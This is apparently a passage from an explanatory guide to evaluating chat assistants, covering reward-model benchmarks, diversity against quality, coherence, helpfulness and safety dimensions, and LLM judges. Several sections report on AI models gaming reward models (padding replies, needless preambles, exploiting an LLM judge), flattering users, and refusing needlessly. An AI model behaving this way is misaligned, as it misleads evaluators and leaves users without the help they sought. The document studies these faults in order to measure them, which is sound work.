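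In both RMGAP and PRMB, different models have the highest pairwise accuracy and the highest best-of-N score. On RMGAP, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series had the highest pairwise accuracy. A much larger Qwen model, which Zhou and Li prompted to rank all four replies, had the highest best-of-N score, but it beat the Skywork model by only 0.1 points.

The Skywork model was also much more consistent. Zhou and Li worded each request in three ways and counted how often a model put the four replies in the same order every time. The order stayed the same in 58 per cent of cases with Skywork's scores and 16 per cent with the Qwen ranking. This is a demanding test, since four replies can be ordered in 24 ways, but rewording the request still changed Skywork's order in about four cases out of ten.

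Some of the errors reward models make on RMGAP may be errors in the benchmark, because a supposedly unsuitable reply could sometimes suit the request well enough. Language models wrote both the requests and the replies, and people inspected a random fifth of the data.

The result for personal criteria needs a different explanation, because in the main test the reward models did not see the user's history and so had no direct information about what this user wanted. Ma and colleagues think the models beat chance because personal criteria partly overlap with what most people like.

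The rejected replies were also slightly lower in general quality, although the benchmark aims for equal quality. On questions about society and culture, human annotators rated their helpfulness 4.30 out of 5, compared with 4.97 for the chosen replies. Adding the user's past questions to the input lowered accuracy. When a separate model first turned those questions into explicit criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level.

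In the counselling test, the reward models did better with obvious lapses than with slow damage. The six models that Zhou and colleagues examined closely had an average pairwise accuracy of 85.8 per cent when the fault was misbehaviour, such as judging the client, and 79.4 per cent when it was a bad effect of treatment, such as a loss of hope. However, the models scored only a single next reply, after reading summaries of earlier sessions and the latest turns. The test therefore did not measure how well they could evaluate a whole course of therapy.

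Larger reward models are not always more accurate. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 was less accurate than the 7-billion-parameter version in all three subject areas. The subject can matter more than the size. Two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, were two points apart in pairwise accuracy on RMGAP but more than ten points apart on the counselling dialogues. Before relying on a reward model, a team should test it on the kind of conversation it will score.

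### Does a better benchmark score lead to better replies?

Ma and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of the replies it helps produce. Each of six reward models picked the best of 16 replies from a small language model and, separately, was used to train that language model. An LLM judge given the user's criteria then scored the resulting replies. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for picking replies and 0.37 for training.

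Two earlier collections of personalised comparisons did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Six models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark faithfully predicts practical performance. With six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The narrow margins of error they report for each model's accuracy do not make up for the small number of models.

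Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between reward models' scores on the counselling benchmark and the quality of the replies those models picked. For RewardBench 2, a general benchmark with no counselling in it, the correlation was 0.63. They measured quality by using embeddings to compare each reply with the counsellor's, so a sensible reply that took another approach could score lower. The counselling benchmark may predict reply quality better, but a difference of 0.07 across a handful of models is weak evidence.

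### When several replies are equally good

A team that trains for variety hopes that B's ten dinner ideas will all be about equally good. Reward models are not well suited to scoring such replies, because preference data mostly teaches them to separate better replies from worse ones. In the second half of their study of the artificial hivemind, Jiang and colleagues tested this with 15 replies to each of 50 open-ended queries. They had 25 people rate each reply from 1 to 5 and compared the average ratings with the scores from six highly ranked reward models.

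The reward models' scores tracked the human averages less well when replies were similar in quality or divided the raters. The same happened when people chose between two replies, and when LLM judges replaced the reward models. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to replies that people like equally, and that an assistant trained on those scores learns to favour one of them.

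Part of the drop would occur even with a perfect scorer. If individual ratings of a reply have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 1.2/√25, or 0.24. Replies whose true averages differ by less than that will come out in a largely random order, which no score can reliably predict. The groups with the most disagreement were also small, with 15 to 120 of the 750 replies (2 to 16 per cent).

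The study gives good reason to distrust small score differences between replies that people like about equally, but it does not show how much of the problem lies in the reward models. Researchers could find out by splitting the raters in half and measuring how well one half's ratings predict the other's on the same replies. If the halves agree closely where the reward model fails, the error comes from the reward model.

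People's judgments and an automatic score differed more sharply in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method called BACo. BACo combines a base model with its aligned version, which has been further trained to follow instructions. With Llama 3, ten replies from the base model contained 8.13 distinct answers on average and had a mean reward of 1.28. Ten from the aligned version contained 2.58 distinct answers on average and had a mean reward of 7.62. BACo switches between the two as it writes a reply. Its best variant uses the aligned version for punctuation and formatting, and the base model for words where the base model's prediction of the next word is uncertain.

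Wang and colleagues first adjusted the settings so that BACo and the aligned model had almost the same automatic quality score (5.85 and 5.93, respectively). Four computer-science students then rated three replies from each system to each of 20 prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of requests with many good answers. BACo averaged 4.04 out of 5 and the aligned model 2.83. On 20 prompts from real chatbot conversations, the gap was smaller, with BACo averaging 3.83 and the aligned model 3.44.

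Wang and colleagues report reward scores of 5.85 and 5.93 without naming the model that produced them. Their other reward scores come from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, so these two probably do too.

An example from the study suggests why people disagreed with the score. A 74-year-old woman in Corfu wants an email inviting her boyfriend in Munich to visit more often. The aligned model wrote three emails at a high temperature, 1.45, and two of them turned into strings of unrelated words. The raters gave those two 2.8 and 3.5, and the intact one 4.5. BACo's three emails stayed readable and received ratings between 4.3 and 4.8. The raters had instructions to put fluency first, which gave them good reason to mark down the broken text.

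The automatic score may have fallen too little when a reply turned into nonsense halfway through. That is a likelier explanation for this result than people valuing variety more than reward models do. The comparison also tested BACo against a weakened rival. The aligned model had scored 7.62 at its default settings in the earlier test, and people might have rated those replies above both systems' replies. The study is small, with four raters and 40 prompts in all, but the raters agreed closely about quality and the gap on NoveltyBench is large.

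A few bad replies are easy to miss in an average. Three replies that score 8, 8 and 2 have the same average as three that each score 6. Before concluding from matching mean rewards that B is as good as A, the team should compare the full spread of scores and read each version's lowest-scoring replies. It should also read a random sample, because the reward model may have given a broken reply a decent score.

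### When the evaluator also supplied the training signal

Errors in a reward model matter more once something selects for high scores. Suppose each score is the sum of a reply's true quality and an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the team picks the highest-scoring of 16 replies, that reply's score will be about 2.5 above average, but only about 1.25 of that gain will come from higher quality, and the rest will come from error.

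In this example, selection still improves the replies. Training can go further wrong, because it can produce replies unlike any in the preference data and keep adding whatever the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones on its choices. As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law.

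Writing longer replies is a well-known way to exploit a reward model. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 for every 50 extra words, whatever they contain. If B's replies are 100 words longer than A's but otherwise score the same, they gain 0.2, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 55 per cent preference for B. In a real case, a GLM model learned to write needless preambles while training with MoDA. The team can check for this effect by comparing only replies of similar length.

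Gehrmann's survey lists other weaknesses of reward models. They can favour confident answers, style over content, and answers that agree with the user, which human raters also favour. The survey cites a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning can produce errors that are harder for people to notice. If so, asking people to check the replies afterwards would catch only some of these errors.

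Changing the type of evaluator changes the errors but doesn't remove them. Before learned reward models became common, researchers trained text generators on word-overlap scores, and some of the generators produced more matching words but less fluent sentences. The dialogue models in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* exploited flaws in an LLM judge instead.

If the same reward model decided during training which replies were good enough to earn a diversity reward, version B's unchanged reward score is probably too high, because B has had many chances to learn that model's blind spots. A reward model that wasn't used in training is a better evaluator, but two reward models that learned from similar preference data can still overrate the same things.

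### The same mistakes under two names

Gehrmann argues that researchers who study reward models and those who study evaluation metrics keep running into the same problems because they seldom learn from each other. In a count of citations from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10 per cent crossed between the two fields, while almost 40 per cent of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on reward models. The count identified subjects by keywords in titles and abstracts, so the percentages are approximate.

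Researchers working on metrics and on reward models have both had to deal with scores that respond to the wrong features and with systems that learn to exploit them. Both also have to consider calibration. In a calibrated reward model, a score difference of 0.4 between two replies would mean that 60 per cent of people prefer the higher-scoring one. Gehrmann points out that metrics researchers know calibration is a common weakness, yet reward-model benchmarks usually record only whether the right reply ranked first. A model can do well on these benchmarks even if its score differences are far too large or too small, which matters to anyone who reads the difference between A and B as a degree of preference.

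Two small experiments support the case. The first used difficult pairs of translations from a reward-model benchmark, where the task was to pick the one that people had rated higher. Gehrmann added CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with only 550 million parameters, which the benchmark's creators had not tried. It was right 86 per cent of the time on translations from English into Chinese, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4o and 79 per cent for Aya Expanse, a model with 32 billion parameters. On translations from English into German, it came within a point of the best result. It did worse than both models on translations into English. From Chinese, for example, it was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for GPT-4o.

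The second experiment did the reverse, testing general language models on a benchmark for metrics. The models judged whether a summary contained only what the original article supported. Their answers correlated with human judgements at 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a model trained for this task. The specialised model had learned from the same collection of judgements, so it may have picked up the annotators' habits as well as the task. Gehrmann allows that quirks in the human labels could explain part of the gap.

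These results show that a small specialised scorer can beat a much larger general one on its own task. They are weaker evidence about reward models like those Huo and colleagues describe, because the general models in both experiments were language models that can also act as prompted judges. All of these general models now have stronger successors.

In the second experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict on 89 per cent of the summaries, although human annotators had agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time. Each model's agreement with people was much lower, at about 70 to 74 per cent. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features of the text. If two automatic evaluators both favour version B, the second verdict may therefore add little evidence.

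Gehrmann wants the two fields to share their methods but to use different scores for training and evaluation, because of Goodhart's law. The team comparing A and B could follow this advice by scoring both versions with a reward model that was not used to train B. It could then collect a few hundred human choices between replies to its own dinner requests and check whether about 60 per cent of people prefer a reply that scores 0.4 higher.

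## Choosing what to measure besides diversity: coherence, helpfulness and safety

One average reward score can hide different mistakes in versions A and B, so the team has to score several qualities of a conversation separately. Researchers call these qualities dimensions, and their lists have ranged from two to eighteen.

### From failures to dimensions

What to measure besides diversity depends on what the assistant is for. If it helps people cook, the team can start by listing the failures that would hurt a cook. The assistant might forget an allergy, give quantities for two when six people are coming, or fail to warn someone against slicing salad on a board that has just held raw chicken. These failures call for measures of coherence, helpfulness and safety. An assistant that helps people write poems would need a different list, with dull replies perhaps near the top.

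For each failure, the team can ask whether its diversity score or reward score would change noticeably if the failure became twice as common. If neither score would, the failure needs its own measure.

Each dimension then needs a definition that two people can apply to the same conversation with the same result. "Does this reply contradict anything the assistant said earlier?" is a better question than "Is this a good reply?" because annotators know what evidence to look for. Clear definitions are hard to write. Mendonça and colleagues asked three annotators whether 100 dialogues made common sense, and their instructions gave drinking coffee as a summer refreshment as an example of a lapse, which people who like iced coffee might dispute. The annotators' answers correlated with the group's average at 0.65 for common sense and 0.70 for coherence. Both figures somewhat overstate agreement,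 because each annotator's own answers are part of the average and all three worked in the same laboratory.

The team can test a definition with little effort by having two people separately score the same 30 conversations. Where they disagree, the team should rewrite the definition before collecting more scores.

A dimension is not worth paying annotators to score if nearly every conversation gets full marks. The same three annotators found no fluency problems in any of GPT-3.5's 100 dialogues, so a fluency score could not have distinguished between them. For version B, the team should still keep an automatic check for broken text like the unfinished DDPO stories.

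The team can also drop a dimension if its scores rise and fall with another's in every comparison. If this happens with "relevant" and "on topic", one of the two questions is enough.

### Earlier lists and what developers want now

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google (2020) evaluated the chatbot Meena on only two dimensions. Raters judged whether each reply made sense in its context (sensibleness) and whether it was specific to that context (specificity). If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is sensible but not specific. In pilot studies, further questions had added no information, and more subjective ones had lowered agreement between raters.

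A deliberately useless bot showed why it was not enough to ask only whether a reply was sensible. It answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok", and raters called 70 per cent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 per cent for DialoGPT, a real neural chatbot of the time. But none of the useless bot's replies were specific, compared with 39 per cent of DialoGPT's, so DialoGPT had the higher average of the two scores, at 51 per cent to 35. Raters disagreed even on these simple questions. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity.

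*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which describes Google's next chatbot, adds three measures to sensibleness and specificity. The first is interestingness, because a reply can be sensible and specific but dull, such as telling a user who asks how to throw a ball to pick it up and then throw it. The other two are safety and groundedness (whether known sources support a reply's factual claims), because an interesting reply can still be harmful or false. With separate scores, the developers could read the replies that did badly on safety and work on that fault alone.

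In their rating scheme, a reply that a rater marked as not sensible automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting. This rule artificially creates part of any correlation between the three scores.

FED, a 2020 dataset that Mendonça and colleagues review, covers eighteen dimensions of dialogue quality. Eight apply to single replies, such as whether the reply is correct or fluent, and ten to the whole conversation, such as whether the assistant recovers from errors. A list this long can catch unusual faults, but some of its items, such as "interesting" and "engaging", are hard to tell apart. In 2021, by contrast, researchers at Anthropic summed up their aims for an assistant in three words: helpful, honest and harmless.

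Developers now care more about the assistant's effect on people than its skill at conversation. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values. It announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The table paraphrases the explanations of these values in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) and adds an invented example of a failure for each.

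| Value | What it means | A failure to look for in a cooking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Helping people pursue what matters to them | It offers ten-minute meals to someone who wants to spend the afternoon cooking |
| Harm minimisation | Keeping to firm safety limits and thinking about likely consequences | It overlooks the board that held raw chicken |
| Honesty and transparency | Being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of | It makes up a cooking time and states it with confidence |
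| Human agency | Helping people understand, choose and act for themselves | It keeps changing a menu that the user has settled on |
| Care | Attending to everyone affected and doing reliable work | It forgets the guest who cannot eat nuts |

These values are aims, so a team still has to turn them into questions that raters can answer. One failure can fall under several values, as the nut allergy does. The values also often conflict, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases, where raters most need it. Coherence is not among the five values, although an assistant that forgets what a user said can hardly be faithful to what they want.

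### Coherence

In a coherent conversation, each reply fits the turn before it, agrees with what the assistant said earlier, and takes account of what the user has said. A rater can judge fit from the last turn or two, but needs the whole conversation to judge consistency and recall.

Suppose a user tells version B in the first turn that their oven is broken. B recommends dal and says it takes 30 minutes. When the user asks whether to soak the lentils, B replies with a recipe for bean stew, which doesn't answer the question. It later says the dal needs two hours, which contradicts its earlier answer. When the user then asks for a pudding, B suggests baked apples, which need an oven. If the team samples that last reply ten times, it might get baked apples, crumble, brownies and seven other puddings that all need an oven. This set would have an excellent diversity score even though the user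 couldn't make any of the puddings.

The team can measure coherence by asking raters a yes-or-no question about each kind of fault and having them note the turn where it occurs. To test recall, the team can also state a fact in the first turn, make a request in the fifth turn that depends on it, and count how often the assistant ignores the fact. For example, the user could say they have no oven and later ask for a recipe. Scoring this takes little judgement because the rater only has to check whether the recipe needs an oven.

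A model may also answer less well in the middle of a conversation. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking requests from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of single questions, and putting a conversation on related topics before each one. GPT-4.1 judged whether a model's reply to the request was better at the end of the conversation or when the same model was given the request alone. If the conversation made no difference, each kind of reply should win half the time.

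For nine of the ten models, the replies given in conversation won less than half the time. GPT-5 Chat's replies won 40.2 per cent of the time. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose replies won 53.2 per cent of the time.

The gap looks smaller in a second comparison, in which Graf and colleagues matched both kinds of reply against GPT-4's answer to the request alone. GPT-5 Chat won 83.5 per cent of the time in conversation and 88.5 per cent on single questions, but GPT-4.1's win rate was less than a point lower in conversation and GPT-5 Nano's was no lower. In the first comparison, GPT-5 Nano's replies in conversation won only 41.1 per cent of the time against its own single replies. The results may differ partly because only the comparison with GPT-4 corrects for length. A reply that builds on earlier answers can reasonably be shorter, and a judge that favours long replies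 would score it lower.

TurnWise measures how well a model responds when a request follows earlier conversation, which is only one part of coherence. It does not test recall, because every request made sense by itself and a model could answer it without using the earlier turns. GPT-4 also wrote the assistant's earlier turns, so the models never had to handle their own previous mistakes.

The study's training experiment gives stronger evidence that testing only single questions can miss a large change. Graf and colleagues trained a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, on 10,000 additional synthetic conversations. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.0 to 24.1 per cent in conversation but only from 23.9 to 25.1 per cent on single questions. The difference between versions A and B could also appear mainly in conversation, so the team should test both versions on the same requests with and without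 a preceding conversation.

### Helpfulness

For factual questions, Thoppilan and colleagues count a reply as helpful only if the user has checked that it is correct and finds it useful. When someone wants to get something done, the definition has to include the result. The natural unit to evaluate is then the whole task, which may take one turn or several.

A reply can look helpful without finishing the task. Suppose a user with £15 to feed six guests asks for a shopping list. Across ten attempts, version B produces ten different menus, each with neat headings and a friendly remark about the party. None includes prices, and several would cost £30. A rater skimming them might give them high marks, and they would certainly score well on a diversity metric, but the user still does not know what to buy with £15.

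*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) measured both how helpful conversations looked and whether they achieved anything. Nine models each held 2,620 conversations with a simulated user and could use software tools to get information. Each conversation began with a vague request and continued with two follow-ups. In one, the user asked when "a big game" was, and the assistant had to find out that they meant a Lakers basketball game in October.

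An LLM judge used a rubric to score each conversation on consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability, and Gholami and colleagues combined the scores into a weighted average. The judge separately decided whether the assistant had fully met the user's need on each of the three requests. The table shows results for four of the nine models.

| Model | Rubric score (0 to 1) | Requests completed | Conversations with all three completed |
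|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 | 56.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 | 69.6% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.759 | 67.5% | 36.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 67.9% | 37.7% |

Across the nine models, the rankings by rubric score and by completion rate had a correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the best rubric score but the second-worst completion rate, and GLM-5.2 was second for completion but seventh on the rubric.

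Efficiency explains much of GPT-5.4-mini's result. It averaged 3.6 tool calls per conversation, the fewest of any model, and had the highest efficiency score. An assistant that looks up little information and writes a fluent answer can do well on such a rubric even when the answer is not what the user needed. In one conversation, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.925 on the rubric but failed all three requests.

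With so few models, a single one can change the correlation a great deal. Without GPT-5.4-mini, it would be about 0.64. The parts of the rubric also differ in how well they track completion. Across all nine models, the rank correlation with completion is about 0.60 for the correctness score and about 0.15 for the efficiency score. The rubric therefore contained useful information about task completion, but averaging the scores obscured much of it.

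Gholami and colleagues also compared the judge's ratings with people's. Kappa was 0.68 for task completion, and weighted kappa was 0.53 for the five rubric qualities. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Still, they suggest that people and machines agree more easily on whether a task succeeded than on how good the conversation was.

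Completion scores also contain errors. Every model was scored as completing fewer follow-ups than opening requests, but the judge saw only the tool results from the current request, so it could fail an assistant that correctly reused something it had looked up earlier. Nobody has measured how much of the drop comes from such mistakes.

The cooking team can avoid some of these problems by writing down what counts as success before reading any replies. For the shopping list, success could mean that the ingredients feed six people and cost no more than £15 at a named shop.

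### Safety

An assistant is safe if it gives no advice that could foreseeably cause serious harm and addresses any danger the conversation reveals. Raters can spot some harmful content in a single reply, such as instructions for mixing two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas. Other dangers become apparent only when someone combines information from several turns.

In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around dangers of this kind. In one of its 195 conversations, a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later proposes making a cold tomato dish on the same board, which now looks empty. The later request isn't dangerous by itself. Version B could suggest ten different tomato salads that all suit the request, and each could make the guests ill if B doesn't mention washing the board.

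DailySafe scores the whole conversation yes or no for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. To count as safe, the assistant must address the particular danger once there is enough evidence of it, and must not give unsafe advice in any turn. A general warning to be careful is not enough, and a later correction does not make up for unsafe advice, because the user may already have acted on it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed this way when it approved the board for the tomatoes and then said that the user must wash it.

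To count as helpful, the assistant must move the user towards their goal with practical guidance, a safe alternative or a necessary question. A needless refusal fails on helpfulness. Without a separate helpfulness score, a team could make its assistant look safer by having it refuse more often.

Among 16 models, Claude Opus 5.5 was safe in 92.7 per cent of conversations and helpful in 94.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 was safe in 55.0 per cent and helpful in 60.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge, so its own result needs some caution. On a sample of 300 conversations, the judge's verdicts matched manual checks 89.7 per cent of the time for safety and 88.0 per cent for helpfulness. Deng and colleagues do not correct these figures for chance agreement. If the judge and the checkers each called 57 per cent of the sample safe, the average across the models, the safety figure would correspond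 to a kappa of about 0.79.

The two scores rank the 16 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of about 0.99, so one of them looks unnecessary under the rule for dropping dimensions. However, some of this correlation is built in, because the same unsafe advice can make a conversation fail on both scores. Strong models also tend to do better than weak ones at nearly everything, so any two dimensions can look alike when the models compared differ widely in ability.

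Training can move the safety and helpfulness scores in opposite directions. A safety method called Think-in-Safety raised the safety rate of one small Qwen model from 6.2 to 7.7 per cent and lowered its helpfulness rate from 8.4 to 6.0 per cent. With 195 conversations, that is a gain of about three conversations on safety and a loss of about five on helpfulness, so the result is weak evidence by itself. But a team comparing A with B is studying the effect of a change in training, so it should drop a dimension only if the two scores also move together between versions of its own assistant.

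A matched pair of conversations gives a more direct test of needless caution. Deng and colleagues took 60 cases and changed one earlier message in each so that the danger either remained or disappeared, but kept the final request the same. In one case, a user wants to drive a vehicle that is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance. Claude Opus 5.5 told users to go ahead in 3.3 per cent of the dangerous versions and 73.3 per cent of the harmless ones. GPT-6 Sol was less cautious in both, at 17.2 and 85.0 per cent. An assistant that ignored the earlier message would have the same rate in both versions. Replies that asked the user for more information were not counted as going ahead, so not all the remaining hesitation is a fault.

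The number of turns does not seem to be the main difficulty. When Deng and colleagues put all of a user's messages and pictures into one request, the average safety rate fell slightly, from 57.4 to 56.2 per cent. The rate rose for seven models and fell for nine. Many models failed to connect the raw chicken with the tomatoes even when both facts were in the same message.

### When to add accuracy, empathy or autonomy

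Factual accuracy deserves its own score when users will act on claims they cannot easily check, such as a safe temperature for cooked chicken. Thoppilan and colleagues use two related measures:

groundedness = (replies with supported factual claims) / (replies with factual claims)

informativeness = (replies with supported factual claims) / (all replies)

Suppose 60 of version A's 100 replies make factual claims, and reliable sources support 48 of those replies. A's groundedness is 80 per cent (48 of 60) and its informativeness is 48 per cent (48 of 100). Version B makes factual claims in only 20 of its 100 replies, and sources support 18 of those, so its groundedness is 90 per cent but its informativeness is 18 per cent. B is more reliable partly because it makes factual claims less often. Both measures also depend on the accuracy of the sources, since a reply can faithfully repeat an error.

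Empathy matters when users are upset or ask for support. It means recognising what the person feels and responding to it, which takes more than a polite tone. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from DailySafe, tested five older models on emotionally difficult conversations. A simulated user grew more hostile over several turns, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 10 for respectful tone, ethical guidance, empathy and engagement.

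The study also measured how varied each model's replies were within a conversation. Cosmo-3B, a small model trained for considerate conversation, was the second most varied by both distinct-n and self-BLEU. It also scored lowest on all four qualities, averaging 4.3, while the other models averaged between 7.0 and 7.8. The comparison is slightly unfair because the other models were instructed to be considerate and Cosmo-3B was not. Even so, the diversity metrics alone would not have revealed how poorly it did on the four qualities.

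In the same study, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on emotional support scored higher than the original for empathy (6.8 against 6.5) but lower for ethical guidance (6.4 against 6.6). When Gemini 2.5 scored the same replies, the gain in empathy almost disappeared, while the loss in ethical guidance grew to about half a point. The evidence that the training worsened ethical guidance is therefore better than the evidence that it improved empathy, although neither is strong. GPT-4o's scores for ethical guidance had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings.

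Respect for autonomy matters when an assistant advises users on their own choices. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a person really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

An assistant can fail by pushing its own preference or by leaving out something the user needs to know. Suppose a user has settled on an expensive beef dish as a treat. Version B might argue for lentils in every turn, with a new and well-phrased reason each time, or it might praise the plan without mentioning that two guests are vegetarian. Raters can check whether the assistant raised any important fact the user seemed to have missed, and whether it then helped with the plan the user chose. Flattery needs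 particular attention because it can raise approval scores. The updated Spec rules out telling people what the model thinks they want to hear, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

### Does one overall preference already cover all this?

A sceptic could say that these separate scores are unnecessary. People who choose between two conversations already consider coherence, helpfulness and safety without being given a list of criteria, and their choice can also reflect qualities that no list includes, such as charm. Since the team has to decide between A and B, it might as well ask people which they prefer.

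The Meena study offers some support. Adiwardana and colleagues separately asked people whether each reply was human-like. Across the chatbots and a human comparison, the average of sensibleness and specificity accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in those ratings (R² = 0.96). If one simple question gives nearly the same ranking as two detailed ones, the detailed ones may not be worth asking.

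But those chatbots differed enormously in quality, so almost any sensible measure would have ranked them in a similar order. A and B are much closer in quality. The raters also judged single replies to short exchanges, so they could not have seen an assistant contradict itself ten turns later. Human-likeness is also not the same as preference, since an answer can be very human and no help at all.

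A bigger problem is that people's preferences can reflect only what they noticed. Someone who has forgotten the raw chicken may prefer the conversation with the most appealing salad. The sceptic can reply that we should measure informed preferences, which people form after learning about the chicken, the cost of the shopping and any false claims. That is a good answer in principle, but somebody must first check each conversation for danger, completion and accuracy, which is most of the work of scoring the dimensions.

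An overall preference, like a single reward score, cannot show what changed. If version B is more helpful than version A but less safe, people might choose each half the time, and the team would see only a tie.

Still, the overall question takes little effort to add, and it can reveal gaps in the list. The team should ask it first, so that the detailed questions don't influence the answer. If people clearly prefer A but every dimension shows a tie, the team has probably left out something they care about, and can look for it in the conversations where the preference was strongest.

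## Using a language model to score each dimension

The team now has thousands of conversations to score for coherence, helpfulness and safety. An LLM judge can do this for far less money than people can. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, paid clinicians in Rwanda about $9.17 for each reply they rated, while the most expensive of five LLM judges cost about 12 cents per reply. But a judge can be good at scoring one dimension and poor at another, so the team has to check its scores on each dimension against human labels.

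### From a rubric to a score

Scoring starts with a rubric that describes what earns each score on one dimension. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) used three-point rubrics to evaluate coding agents, which are language models that edit software. Each agent had to fix a real software fault by talking to a simulated user, whose opening request left out key details. For coherence, each of the agent's turns must follow from the messages before it, and the turns together must steer the conversation towards a solution. An agent scores 3 for meeting both conditions, 2 for one and 1 for neither.

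For the cooking assistant, the conditions could be that no reply contradicts an earlier one and that every suggestion respects what the user has said. The judge reads the whole conversation with its turns numbered, scores only the assistant's side, and gives the number of any turn that loses a point. If it gives version B a 2 because the baked apples in turn 7 need an oven and the user's oven is broken, a team member can check the reason in seconds.

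Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the team should run the judge several times and average the scores. Averaging also breaks ties. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, achieved much the same effect by using the probability P(v) that the model assigned to each score v:

score = Σ v · P(v), summed over v = 1 to 5.

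If the judge gives one reply a 60 per cent chance of a 4 and a 40 per cent chance of a 5, the score is 4.4. If it gives another reply a 60 per cent chance of a 4 and a 40 per cent chance of a 3, the score is 3.6. Taking only the most likely score would give both replies a 4.

Running a judge more times reduces only the random part of its error. Williams and colleagues ran each judge three times on the same replies. Weighted kappa averaged 0.90 between runs of the same judge but only 0.22 between a judge and a clinician.

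The last step is to compare the judge's scores with human labels on conversations that were not used to write the rubric. If the team rewrites the rubric twenty times to make the judge agree with the same 100 labels, some of that agreement will come from quirks of those conversations.

### Separate calls, scores and comparisons

Scoring every dimension in one call saves money, but an assistant's friendly tone may then raise its scores on other dimensions too, which is known as a halo effect. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, guarded against this by asking about one requirement per call, such as whether a list of flowers avoids those toxic to the user's cat. Separate calls also let the team reword its safety rubric without affecting the coherence scores. They cost more, however, because with five dimensions and three runs, the judge model must process each conversation 15 times.

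The judge can either score each conversation or choose the better of two. Comparison is useful when two versions of an assistant, A and B, are both good. Each might get a 3 for most conversations, while a judge given both may pick B because its instructions are easier to follow. But if both versions suggest cheese to a user who can't eat dairy, the judge can still pick a winner. Only separate scores can show that, say, 2 per cent of B's conversations are unsafe. Scoring is also easier to extend to many systems. King and Flanigan tested 12, which would make 66 pairs to compare.

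Whole conversations are hard to compare because they diverge. If assistant A asks how many dinner guests are coming and assistant B doesn't, the user's next messages will differ, and by the fifth turn the judge may be comparing plans for different dinners. Comparisons therefore work better on two replies to the same conversation so far. Yes-or-no scores are suited to safety and task completion.

A judge may also favour a reply because it comes first or second, so the team should show the judge each pair in both orders. Suppose B wins 64 of 100 comparisons when its reply comes first and 50 of 100 when it comes second. B's win rate is then the average, 57 per cent, and the 14-point difference shows how strongly order affects this judge.

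### Agreeing on conversations and agreeing on rankings

King and Flanigan collected human scores for 360 conversations, 30 from each system, to check their judge, Gemma 4 31B. Weighted kappa was 0.70 for naturalness (how easy the agent is to understand and talk to) and 0.51 for coherence.

The judge agreed only moderately with people about single conversations, but it ranked most pairs of systems as people did. It put all 42 pairs in the same order as people for naturalness, and 84.3 per cent of 51 pairs for coherence.

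This is possible because kappa compares scores for single conversations, whereas the ranking compares averages over 30. Suppose the judge's score for one conversation differs from a person's by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6. The error in the difference between two systems' averages then has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √(2/30), or about 0.15. If people put the systems 0.3 points apart, the judge will order them correctly about 97 per cent of the time. Kappa also falls if the judge consistently scores lower than people do, but the order stays the same.

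The ranking test also left out the hardest pairs, because King and Flanigan counted only those of the 66 possible pairs whose human scores differed significantly. That excluded 24 pairs for naturalness and 15 for coherence, and a pair as close as A and B might well have been excluded too. The 84.3 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the judge could tell A from B.

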